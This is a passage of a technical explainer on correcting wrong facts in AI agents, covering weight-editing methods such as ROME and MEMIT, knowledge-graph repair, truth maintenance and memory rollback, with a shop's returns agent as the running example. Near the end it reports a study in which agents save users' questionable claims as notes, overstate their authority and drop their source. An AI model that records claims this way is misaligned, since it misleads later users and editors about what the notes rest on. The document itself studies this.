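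4. **Update the weights.** One formula writes the new pair into the table:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$\hat{W}$ is the new table, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the shift from the value the old table returns to the value the engineer wants. $C$ is the key covariance, which records how strongly keys from ordinary text use each direction and how their entries vary together. Its inverse, $C^{-1}$, directs the change away from heavily used directions. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, and the denominator is a single number that makes $\hat{W}k_*$ equal exactly $v_*$. The added table is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

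Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. For similar subjects, such as another physicist, the old answer had to stay more probable.

| Method, on GPT-2 XL | Edited fact | Same fact, reworded | Similar subjects unchanged |
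|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME did much better than fine-tuning at changing the fact in all its wordings without changing facts about similar subjects. That doesn't prove the model had stored the fact in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between editing a fact and locating it by tracing, and Meng and colleagues themselves suspected that any middle layer could hold a given fact.

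"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a way to study how models store knowledge rather than as a practical method for large-scale changes. ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The paper did not investigate logical or numerical knowledge, so its tests don't cover facts like the shop's returns policy.

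### Which other facts move

The formula shows what happens to other subjects. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, which means that ordinary keys use every direction equally and independently, and suppose every key has length 1. The output for another key $k$ then changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (k_* \cdot k)\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every subject therefore receives the same shift, multiplied by the overlap between its key and the edited subject's key. The table gives each of the shop's subjects an invented key of two numbers.

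| Question | Key | Share of the shift | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the window for standard returns? | (1, 0) | 100% | Yes |
| How long is the window for holiday returns? | (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | No |
| What is the last day to return order 7731? | (0, 1) | 0% | Yes |
| Who pays the postage on standard returns? | (1, 0) | 100% | No |

Holiday returns have their own window, but their key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so they receive 60 per cent of the shift. Whether that changes the answer depends on the later layers. The last return date for order 7731 follows from the new window, but its key is orthogonal to the edited one (they have no overlap), so it receives none of the shift. Like the gradients in fine-tuning, the formula doesn't account for what follows logically from the edited fact. The postage question receives the whole shift because the key depends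 on the subject and not on what is asked about it, so only the penalty in step 3 protects that answer.

With a real covariance the shares differ. The shift shrinks for keys in heavily used directions and can grow for keys in rare ones.

Measurements on real models are consistent with this. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. Near the edit, an average of 65 per cent of these facts changed. The comparison is observational, so something else about closely related facts may contribute to the changes.

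An edit can affect facts that seem unrelated to a human reader. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that edits mainly disturb facts that the model represents similarly, and that even the best existing method severely affected 16.5 per cent of unrelated facts. A tester who picks near misses by reading down a product list could miss many of the affected facts.

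### Testing what follows from an edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark for *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They took facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and wrote rules for 54 relations to work out what else each edit should change. The benchmark contains 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 changes to existing facts, half of them random and half about popular subjects, with an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

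| Test | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Name Prince as Nicholas's sibling |
| Compositionality I | Include Nicholas's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Include Nicholas among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Give the same answer for "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
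| Relation specificity | Leave Prince's mother unchanged |

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT (which extends ROME to many facts at once) and MEND (which trains a second network to predict the weight changes). Average accuracy was only 38 to 66 per cent, even though they counted only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model knew. The models did best on aliases, with at least 86.8 per cent correct in every setting. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5 per cent on logical generalisation and 37.6 per cent on relation specificity. Logical generalisation was especially poor for popular subjects, which have more facts connected to them. On GPT-J, ROME's score on this test was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

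Failing to update the consequences of an edit was only part of the problem. In 200 failures of ROME on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model kept its old answer in 20.5 per cent of cases, avoided answering in 45 per cent (with text such as "unknown"), and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the other 34.5 per cent. Real edits therefore disturb more than the example with two-number keys suggests.

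Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights, gave the best results. On the LLaMA model, this scored 29 points higher than ROME. Retrieval from a knowledge graph adds facts to the prompt in a similar way.

A year later, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* which consequences a model picks up. For an original fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, they calculated

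$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \frac{g_x \cdot g_y}{\|g_x\|\,\|g_y\|}$$

where $g_x$ and $g_y$ are the gradients of the probabilities the unedited model gives to the two original answers. This is the gradient overlap from fine-tuning, divided by the gradients' lengths so that it runs from −1 to 1. It correlated with how well the related fact followed the edit, with a correlation as high as 0.85. The results fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so the figure may partly reflect whether the edit worked at all. They also point out that they had not shown cause and effect.

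When two statements have similar gradients, an edit to one can wrongly carry over to the other. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, although the study's abstract associates such failures with low similarity. The edited models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. In a bilingual Chinese-English model, a fact's gradients in the two languages had almost no overlap, and an edit in one language rarely carried over to the other.

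The models in these studies are now old, but newer editing methods still have the same difficulty. *SUIT* (2025) tested 100 single edits about popular subjects. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that tries to protect existing knowledge, scored 21.0 per cent on logical generalisation, and the SUIT method scored 25.7 per cent. Both scored zero on Compositionality II.

Editing methods score much higher when they are given a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself. Huang and colleagues use logical rules to list nearby facts that should change, and collect others that should stay the same. Their method, JNO, chooses new values together for all the facts that should change, penalising changes more heavily if they are likely to disturb the facts that should stay the same. It makes no edit if the chosen values still don't produce the right answers, which happened for 3.7 per cent of requests.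 On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, JNO scored 72.1 per cent on logical generalisation, compared with 60.5 for AlphaEdit and 53.8 for ROME. All three methods were given the nearby facts to edit, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues or *SUIT*.

*ChainEdit* (2025), which calls logical generalisation the most challenging category, also uses logical rules to spread an edit. For the shop, someone must write down the rules for what follows from a 30-day window before the engineer edits the model. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) instead trains the model on stories that contain the new fact and questions that require reasoning with it. The method remained stable over five batches of updates and caused no drop on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it is closer to fine-tuning than to a small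 calculated change.

### Scores when the model writes its own answers

Even the scores for the edited fact itself depend heavily on the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, took 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets and used editing methods to correct the ones a model had got wrong. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96 per cent. With one edit at a time on Llama 2, the six methods averaged 38.5 per cent when the edited model answered as it would in normal use. That average includes one method that scored 1.2 per cent. ROME scored 58.5 per cent and the best method 61.1.

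The usual editing test helps the model in several ways. The tester asks the question in exactly the words used for the edit and supplies the correct earlier words of the answer at each step, a method called teacher forcing. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, the tester still supplies "Wilhelm" before asking for the next word. The tester then cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and gives credit for partial matches.

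Yang and colleagues changed these conditions in turn on Llama 3, using 3,000 questions. The table shows their results as each change is added. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in an added memory.

| Test conditions | ROME | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| With task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Without teacher forcing | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
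| With a language model judging the whole answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| With the answer running to its natural end | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The largest drop comes from letting the model finish its answer. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the right name or added irrelevant facts. The strictest score may be a little harsh, since some people might accept a right answer followed by an irrelevant remark. But an agent's extra text can matter as much as its answer. If the shop's agent writes "30 days" and then adds that late returns are fine, it has told the customer the wrong thing.

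### Many edits in a row

A shop's facts keep changing, so an engineer would have to edit a model that already contains earlier edits. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another and then checked all of them. FT-M had a success rate of 40.5 per cent, and their detailed results show that the other methods averaged about 2.8 per cent. They report an average of 9.3 per cent for the other methods, but that figure includes FT-M.

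None of the methods was usable in this test. FT-M scored better, but it preserved only 7.2 per cent of unrelated answers on Llama 2, 20.4 per cent on Mistral and 0.4 per cent on Llama 3. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, preserved all unrelated answers but got at most 2.2 per cent of its edits right.

Overlapping keys help explain the collapse. Suppose 1,000 later edits each overlap with an earlier one by only 0.05, and their shifts are as large as the earlier edit's but point in random directions. The shifts partly cancel, but their typical total effect on the earlier edit is still $0.05 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$ times the size of its original shift, enough to swamp it. Yang and colleagues saw this kind of loss in a smaller experiment that used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits. The first batch's success rate fell sharply as they added the later batches,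 which also started with lower success rates.

Developers have responded with regularisation, which adds penalties or constraints that limit what an update can disturb. The version of AlphaEdit that Huang and colleagues use chooses the weight change $\Delta$ by minimising

$$\|\Delta K - R\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

$K$ holds the keys of the new edits and $R$ holds the shifts they need, so the first term is small when the new edits succeed. $K_p$ holds the keys of previous edits, and the second term discourages changes to those edits. The third term keeps the update small. $K_0$ holds a sample of keys for knowledge the engineer wants to protect, and the constraint prevents any change to the outputs for those keys.

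Protecting one key from an edit can make the edit disturb another. In the shop example, an engineer could protect holiday returns, with key (0.6, 0.8), by multiplying the shift by the row (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0). Standard returns still receive 100 per cent of the shift and holiday returns receive none, but order 7731, with key (0, 1), now receives −75 per cent. A real model has thousands of directions, which leaves much more room to avoid such conflicts, though every protected fact and every earlier edit uses some of that room.

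Several recent methods report keeping general ability through thousands of edits:

- *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, instead of adding a change to them. It reports that earlier methods deteriorated significantly over 4,000 edits while its own preserved general ability.
- *HiEdit* (2026) reports scores on general language tasks close to the unedited model's after as many as 20,000 edits.
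- *EngramEdit* (2026) edits stored vectors for short word sequences and penalises large changes to the ones the model often reuses. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six general tasks, though it lost more on one of them.

These are the developers' own results on different models and tests, so they can't show which method is best. Other work suggests the problem isn't solved. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that most existing methods it compared struggled after 6,000 edits made one at a time. Repeated edits to the same subject can cause trouble much sooner, perhaps because they share a key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested such edits by how well the model followed instructions. On Llama 3.1, its own method scored 67.3 per cent after 20 edits and 59.2 per cent after 40.

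### Choosing between memory and evidence

An agent with a knowledge graph has to decide what to do when a retrieved entry contradicts what it remembers. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether editing some facts affects this decision for others. The main experiments made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then used 174 facts about subjects that nobody had edited. For each fact, Anand showed the model a passage and calculated

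$$M = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the passage, $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer the unedited model remembered, and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a competing answer. A positive $M$ means the model favours the competing answer. The further $M$ is from zero, the more confident the model is in its choice.

In a separate retrieval test, each model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for every question. The table shows how often each model answered correctly and its MMLU score.

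| Model | MMLU | Correct answers with retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 59.2% |
| After gentle fine-tuning with an adapter | 62.75% | 47.1% |
| After MEMIT | 60.50% | 45.4% |
| After AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 2.9% |

The gently fine-tuned model's MMLU score stayed the same, but it became much worse at using the documents. Its error rate in choosing between memory and passage rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent in the quarter of decisions where it was most confident. It tended to rely more on its memory, while the model edited with MEMIT became more likely to follow the passage. Random weight changes of the same size as the fine-tuning caused almost none of this damage.

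Although the model's MMLU score didn't change, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.8 to 29.0. The MMLU scores are all multiples of a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests that the test used 400 questions, too few to detect small losses reliably. But random changes that raised perplexity almost as much and cut MMLU to 37.25 per cent did less damage to the model's ranking of its own confidence, so general damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

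The study is a preprint by one author, and on a second model, changing only the order of the edits made the size of the effect vary more than threefold. The retrieval test was also deliberately hard, because every question came with two bad documents. AlphaEdit failed in a different way, scoring 27.5 per cent on a test with four options per question, which is close to guessing. Anand estimated the key covariance from fewer text samples than the published settings specify, which may have made the editing methods less stable.

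Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU, even though edit success stayed at 100 per cent throughout and scores on similar subjects looked normal. A team that checked only those two scores would have released a broken agent. If the shop edits its model's weights and also keeps a knowledge graph, it should test general ability after each round of edits. It should also give the agent current and outdated entries about unedited facts and check which ones the agent follows.

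## Correcting the knowledge graph

If a wrong fact in the graph caused the agent's mistake, an editor has to decide which entry to change and how widely the change should apply, and identify what else depends on the old entry.

### One edit from start to finish

Suppose someone traces the rejected headset refund to the triple (standard returns, window in days, 45), while the shop's policy document gives 30. The agent proposed a refund at 40 days because, according to the graph, the headset was still within its window. A careful correction takes six steps:

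1. Find the entity. The number belongs to "standard returns" and not to "holiday returns", the headset or order 7731. The editor looks for the existing entry before creating one, because a duplicate would leave the wrong number in place.
2. Choose the triple or rule. The number sits in one triple, but the exception for faulty goods needs a rule.
3. Record the source and the dates. The editor notes which document gives the new number, from when it applies, and when she entered it.
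4. Check the constraints. Software tests whether the edited graph still meets the conditions that the shop has set for it.
5. Update derived facts. Order 7731, bought on 1 March, may have a stored last return date of 15 April, which someone calculated from the 45-day window. It should now be 31 March.
6. Keep the old version. The editor marks the old triple as withdrawn, so that searches skip it but people can still restore it or see why the agent made its earlier decisions.

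The right dates in step 3 depend on why the graph contains 45. If someone mistyped it, 45 was never the policy, and the editor withdraws it for every date. If the shop shortened its window on 1 February, 45 was right for earlier purchases, and the editor gives the old triple an end date instead. A customer who bought a headset on 20 January and returns it 40 days later should get his money back, but the agent would refuse him if the graph held only the latest number.

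### How widely the limit applies

The obvious edit, replacing 45 with 30, could reveal another error in the graph. Suppose the graph also lacks the exception for faulty goods, and nobody has noticed because most faulty goods come back within 45 days. With the shorter window, the agent would wrongly refuse faulty goods returned between days 31 and 45.

The table compares four possible edits. The shop lists headsets and speakers under electronics and kettles under kitchenware. The 45-day window still applies to anything an edit doesn't cover.

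| Case | Right decision | 30 days for headsets | 30 days for electronics | 30 days for all goods | 30 days for all goods unless faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working headset, 40 days (the rejected case) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Working speaker, 40 days | Refuse | Refund | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Working kettle, 45 days | Refuse | Refund | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |
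| Faulty headset, 40 days | Refund | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| Faulty kettle, 40 days | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refuse | Refund |

All four edits repair the rejected case. Attaching the limit to headsets leaves two old errors in place and causes one regression. Attaching it to electronics leaves one old error and causes the same regression. Changing the number for all goods removes both old errors but causes two regressions, although the new number is correct. Only the edit that adds the exception gets every case right. For an order $o$, its rule is

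$$\text{refuse}(o) \leftarrow \text{age}(o) > 30 \,\wedge\, \text{not faulty}(o)$$

This rule also has to cover cases where nobody has recorded whether the goods are faulty. If it treats a blank as "not faulty", the agent will refuse customers whose goods have a fault that nobody has entered yet. The agent could instead ask the customer whether the goods are faulty before it decides.

Another weakness of a limit on a category is that it depends on how the shop sorts its products. If an employee later moves headsets from electronics to accessories, the 30-day limit stops applying to them, even though nobody has changed the returns policy.

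### When several repairs pass the checks

Many graphs use SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a standard language for stating conditions on a graph, for the checks in step 4. Each constraint has a selector, which picks out entities, and a shape, which those entities must fit. The shop could require every returns policy to have exactly one window, given as a whole number of days between 0 and 365. If the editor adds 30 but forgets to withdraw 45, "standard returns" has two windows and the checking software reports a violation. Deleting either number makes the graph valid again, so the graph could pass the check with 45 still in place.

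The original mistake would have passed this check, since 45 is a whole number in the permitted range. Constraints check an entry's form, so they miss false entries that have the right form. In the refund example, the reviewer's rejection was the only sign of the error.

Repair programs often choose the valid repair that changes the graph least. *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (Lin, Fierro and colleagues, 2027) gives an example from a ventilation system where this goes wrong. The graph lacks a path between an air-handling unit and the zone it serves, and adding one link satisfies the constraint. But the building's equipment schedule lists a box between the two that regulates the airflow, so the correct repair adds the box, its connection points and several links.

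To test how well a language model chooses between such repairs, Lin and colleagues took graphs of two buildings, which they assumed to be correct, and damaged them in up to 35 places at a time. One was a prototype building with five rooms, for which they wrote the documents themselves. The other was a real laboratory with its own engineering drawings. The model tried to repair each damaged graph twice, once from the graph and constraints alone and once with help from a second agent that could search the building's documents. Its score was

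$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the model's edits that matched the ones needed to undo the damage, and $R$ is the share of the needed edits that the model made. The one-link repair in the ventilation example would score 0, although the graph would pass the check.

| Type of damaged fact | Building | Score without documents | Median change with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that documents usually state, such as what a sensor measures | Laboratory | 0.488 | +0.357 |
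| | Prototype | 0.663 | +0.080 |
| Facts that need translating into the graph's vocabulary | Laboratory | 0.618 | +0.043 |
| | Prototype | 0.627 | +0.051 |
| Links that exist mainly because of how the graph is built | Laboratory | 0.639 | −0.126 |
| | Prototype | 0.595 | +0.035 |

Only 6 of the 960 attempts left a graph that still violated a constraint, so a team that checked only for validity would have passed nearly all of them, including many that didn't restore the original facts. The scores may be somewhat too low, because any repair that differs from the original graph counts as wrong.

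Documents helped most when they stated the missing fact directly. In the laboratory, they improved 77 of the 80 repairs where they did so, but worsened 67 of the 80 repairs to structural links. In one structural-link repair, the model had to reconnect damper 14 to a connection point already in the graph. Without documents, it searched for "Damper 14" and found the point. With documents, it received a description of the duct, searched for "return air duct", found nothing suitable and created a duplicate point. Step 1 of the procedure guards against this mistake.

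Lin and colleagues also trained a small program on practice repairs to decide when the model should have access to the documents. The program did better than never using the documents in all of the six sets except the laboratory's structural links. When they asked a language model to make the same decision, it allowed access at least 99 per cent of the time. The experiment covered one industry and used artificial damage, and every case began with a violation that showed the model where to look. A false but valid entry like the shop's 45 triggers no violation, so the model would not have that guidance.

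Past corrections can also help choose between valid repairs. *Learning How to Correct a Knowledge Base from the Edit History* (Pellissier Tanon, Bourgaux and Suchanek, 2019) extracted rules from edits that had resolved constraint violations in Wikidata, then used them to suggest repairs for similar violations. If the shop's editors had nearly always resolved a double window by keeping the number from the newer policy document, a program could learn to do the same. This method requires a long record of similar mistakes, and the program would also learn any bad habits the editors had. It wouldn't help with a new fact that appears only in the shop's own documents.

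### Repairing a graph from feedback

SAMI, an agent built at Georgia Tech, introduces students on an online master's programme to classmates with shared interests. A language model extracts details such as hobbies and locations from students' introductory posts, and SAMI stores them in a knowledge graph. SAMI had more than 11,000 users over ten semesters, and students often asked for corrections. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes a layer added to SAMI to make these corrections.

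When a student writes "I don't live in New York", this layer compares the message with descriptions of SAMI's tasks to find which task needs correcting. It then classifies the problem as an invented, missed, misread or outdated detail, runs a function that the developers wrote for that task, edits the student's entry and explains the edit to her. Much like the dates in step 3, the classification separates SAMI's errors from changes in a student's circumstances. A student who has moved from Chicago to Seattle is reporting a change, while one whose former home SAMI recorded as her current one is reporting an error.

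Kim and colleagues tested the layer on 20 cases built from real student data, five for each kind of problem. It updated the graph correctly in 18 cases but identified both the task and the problem correctly in only 15, so some updates were right despite a wrong diagnosis. Its errors came mainly from short messages such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary analysis with more detailed messages, it succeeded in all 20 cases.

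This is direct evidence that feedback can correct a graph, but the test is small and doesn't measure SAMI's later recommendations. Deployment was still planned when the paper appeared. SAMI's corrections are also easier than the shop's, because each one concerns a single student, who knows where she lives, while the refund reviewer's click might apply to one headset or to every order.

*EvoGraph-Mem* (Qian and Ren, 2026) uses a graph to store general lessons from an agent's past tasks, which makes scope harder to determine. Each lesson has a text, a list of tasks where it helped, a list where it failed, and a marker showing whether it is active. After each task, a language model decides whether to keep, archive or revise each lesson the agent used, and whether to add a new one. Archived lessons stay in the graph, but the agent no longer retrieves them.

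If the lesson "refuse returns after 30 days" leads the agent to refuse the return of a faulty headset, revising the lesson would archive the old wording and add a version with an exception for faulty items. Archiving the lesson without a replacement would also leave the agent with no lesson for other late returns, such as kettles.

The system ranks active lessons by

$$r = s - \lambda c$$

where $s$ counts the similar past tasks in which a lesson helped, $c$ counts those in which it failed, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of failures. But the published update rules archive a lesson as soon as it fails once, and a revised lesson starts with an empty list of failures. An active lesson therefore never has any failures to count, and $c$ is always 0. A lesson that has helped 50 times could disappear after one mistaken rejection. Qian and Ren acknowledge that noisy feedback may lead the system to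 archive useful lessons.

On planning games, multi-document questions and fact-checking, the system averaged 47.5 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. The same model averaged 43.2 per cent with G-Memory, an earlier graph memory that only adds lessons, and 36.4 per cent with no memory. Revision didn't always help. In the planning games, the full system scored 31 per cent, a version that could archive lessons but not revise them scored 34 per cent, and a version that could do neither scored 26 per cent. One published example of a revision mainly adds advice to consider the context, which is too vague to correct much.

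### Errors that survive deletion

Withdrawing the 45-day triple leaves in place whatever people and programs have already derived from it. Order 7731 may still have its old return date. The agent may have written "customer can return the headset until 15 April" in a summary of an earlier chat, and an employee may have copied the 45-day figure onto a help page. If someone later uses that page to update the graph, the error will return with a source that appears independent.

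Truth maintenance deals with this by recording why a system holds each belief. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle gave each belief one or more justifications. A justification lists beliefs that the system must hold and may also list beliefs that it must not hold. The system holds a belief $n$ only if at least one of its justifications $j$ is satisfied:

$$n \text{ is held} \iff \exists j \in J(n): \; I_j \subseteq B \;\text{ and }\; O_j \cap B = \varnothing$$

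$B$ is the set of beliefs the system currently holds, $J(n)$ is the set of justifications for $n$, and $I_j$ and $O_j$ are the two lists. For the decision to refuse the headset, $I_j$ contains "the headset is 40 days old" and "the window is 30 days", and $O_j$ contains "the headset is faulty". If the customer proves a fault, the justification fails and the system drops the refusal, so nobody has to find and delete it. The system also drops the return date of 15 April when the 45-day window is removed, unless something else justifies that date.

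Justifications must not be circular. If the help page cites the graph and the graph cites the help page, each seems to support the other even after the shop has withdrawn the policy behind both. A truth maintenance system can follow only recorded links. A stored calculation can record its inputs automatically, but an agent that writes free text records its sources only if engineers build it to do so.

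### Rollback in text memories

Recent measurements of this problem come from agents that store their memory as text records, not as triples in a knowledge graph. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, take a failed task in which someone has already identified the faulty records. Their method builds a temporary graph of what the agent read, concluded, did and wrote, and follows the links forward from the faults. If $F$ is the set of faulty records and $r(m)$ is the point where record $m$ entered the task, the set needing repair is

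$$A = \Big(\bigcup_{m \in F} \text{Reach}(r(m))\Big) \setminus P$$

$\text{Reach}$ gives everything that depends on that point, directly or indirectly, and $P$ contains the items with independent support. The method deletes the faulty records, reruns the affected steps that led to the answer, and keeps the rest.

One test case resembles the shop's. An agent had correctly recorded a 30-day refund window for home goods, but a later summary changed it to 45 days. The method found 21 items that depended on the bad summary, deleted the summary, and reran the step that had written it and the steps that led to the final answer. The agent then answered 30 days.

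Wang and colleagues built 150 such cases about shopping, travel and customer support. For comparison, they had a language-model judge read the failed run and choose what to delete and rerun. To measure recurrence, they loaded the repaired records into a fresh agent and asked the final question again. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method, with GPT-4o | Right answer after repair | Wrong again when asked afresh | Right both times | Model calls per case |
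|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided rollback | 128 of 150 (85.3%) | 34 of 128 (26.6%) | 94 | 5.7 |
| Language-model judge | 116 of 150 (77.3%) | 14 of 116 (12.1%) | 102 | 9.8 |
| Rollback that reruns every step it can | 126 of 150 (84.0%) | 9 of 126 (7.1%) | 117 | 24.0 |

Rollback repaired more answers at first, but the judge made more lasting repairs. Of the 34 recurrences after rollback, 25 involved stale records, which should have been replaced but had stayed active. In these cases, the newer record was also missing from the store, and deleting the old one wouldn't restore it, which may explain why the error so often returned.

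The gap between rollback and the judge differed between the models. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, recurrence was 9.1 per cent for rollback and 10.8 per cent for the judge. With Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6.1 and 19.6 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run. The test also repeats the same question, so it doesn't show whether a repair carries over to related cases.

The benchmark also doesn't test the removal of derived records very well. The method considered 143 derived records, classified 141 as having independent support, and removed none. Its standard for support is lenient, since one unaffected source is enough even if that source backs only part of the record. Derived records matter because they can reintroduce an error after it has been corrected. In one travel case, a record from another user had changed a flight's airline from ANA to Qantas, and a summary of the flight had copied the mistake.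 The judge corrected the answer but left the summary unchanged, and the error came back.

Rollback also can't reverse actions outside the agent's records. If the agent has already sent a refund, correcting its memory won't recover the money.

### False claims that users leave behind

Some agents save notes about their users and read them in later conversations, so they can come to treat a user's mistaken claim as fact. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two agent frameworks. The tested agents keep notes in ordinary files, not in a graph. In each task, a user makes a questionable claim in one chat, for example that nobody should ever throw belongings away. The agent then answers related questions in a second chat, where it can see only the notes it chose to save.

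When the agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1 per cent of runs, compared with 35.6 per cent when it had not. Some of this gap may arise because agents save the more persuasive claims, but it was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the saved note presented the claim as more authoritative than the user had, and in 25 per cent it left out that the claim came from the user. Without the source, a later editor cannot easily tell that the note needs checking.

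Mao and colleagues tried several corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often later answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

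Asking the agent to change the note worked better than taking the claim back. Across all subjects, two such requests brought the rate down to about the level of runs in which the agent had saved nothing, but about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. The overall rates include the many runs in which the agent never saved the claim, so they don't show how much the answers improved where a note remained. Treating every note as unverified had the largest effect, but it could also make an agent ignore true notes, and these rates don't measure that.

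Firmly telling the agent not to save the claim worked about as well as two rounds of editing. A shop could similarly stop its agent from adding a customer's account of the returns policy to its notes, or at least make the agent record who gave it.

### Repair without knowing which answers are wrong

An agent could also search its own memory for errors without waiting for a person to reject something. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text and image records from long conversations. After each answer, the model checks whether the records it used contain the facts it needs. If not, it searches the other records, then earlier versions, and finally the original conversation. It repairs the fault it finds and answers again, without being told whether its first answer was right.

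On the Mem-Gallery benchmark, this fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers and broke 44 of 1,244 correct ones (3.5 per cent), raising accuracy from 72.7 to 75.6 per cent. It broke nearly one answer for every two it fixed. On a second benchmark, MemLens, it fixed 10 of 94 wrong answers and broke 3 of 101 correct ones.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the agent already is. If $a$ is its accuracy before repair and the Mem-Gallery rates stay the same, gains and losses balance when

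$$0.201(1-a) = 0.035a$$

which gives $a \approx 0.85$. An agent that was already right more than about 85 per cent of the time would get worse. Human rejections reduce this risk because the system can limit its repairs to answers that someone has refused.

The hardest errors to find were wrong values that looked like good evidence. In a separate experiment with a larger model, Jiang and colleagues planted such values in memory. About 80 per cent were still there at the end of the conversation, and 97 per cent of the resulting wrong answers quoted a record that contained the error. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of these cases. When feedback indicated that the answer was wrong, the model usually attributed the error to its reasoning, because the record appeared to support the answer.

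The shop's agent could make the same mistake with the 45-day window. If the graph, the help page and an old chat summary all list 45 days, checking them against one another will only confirm the error, so someone has to compare them with the policy document. Jiang and colleagues also discarded each repair before the next question, so their results don't show whether a corrected record improves later answers.

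## Whether the agent acts on the corrected graph

Suppose the shop's graph now holds the right rule, which is to refuse a refund after 30 days unless the goods are faulty. A customer asks for a refund on a working kettle bought 45 days ago. The correction helps only if the agent retrieves the rule, determines that it applies, relies on it over what it has memorized, and refuses the refund.

### Four steps from the graph to the refund

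| Step | What should happen | How it could fail for the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The search puts the rule in the prompt | The customer writes "I don't need this any more", and the search finds only a description of the kettle |
| Recognition | The model sees that the rule covers the case | The model treats the message as a cancelled order and not a return |
| Preference | The model trusts the rule over its memory | The model remembers from its training that shops often allow 60 days |
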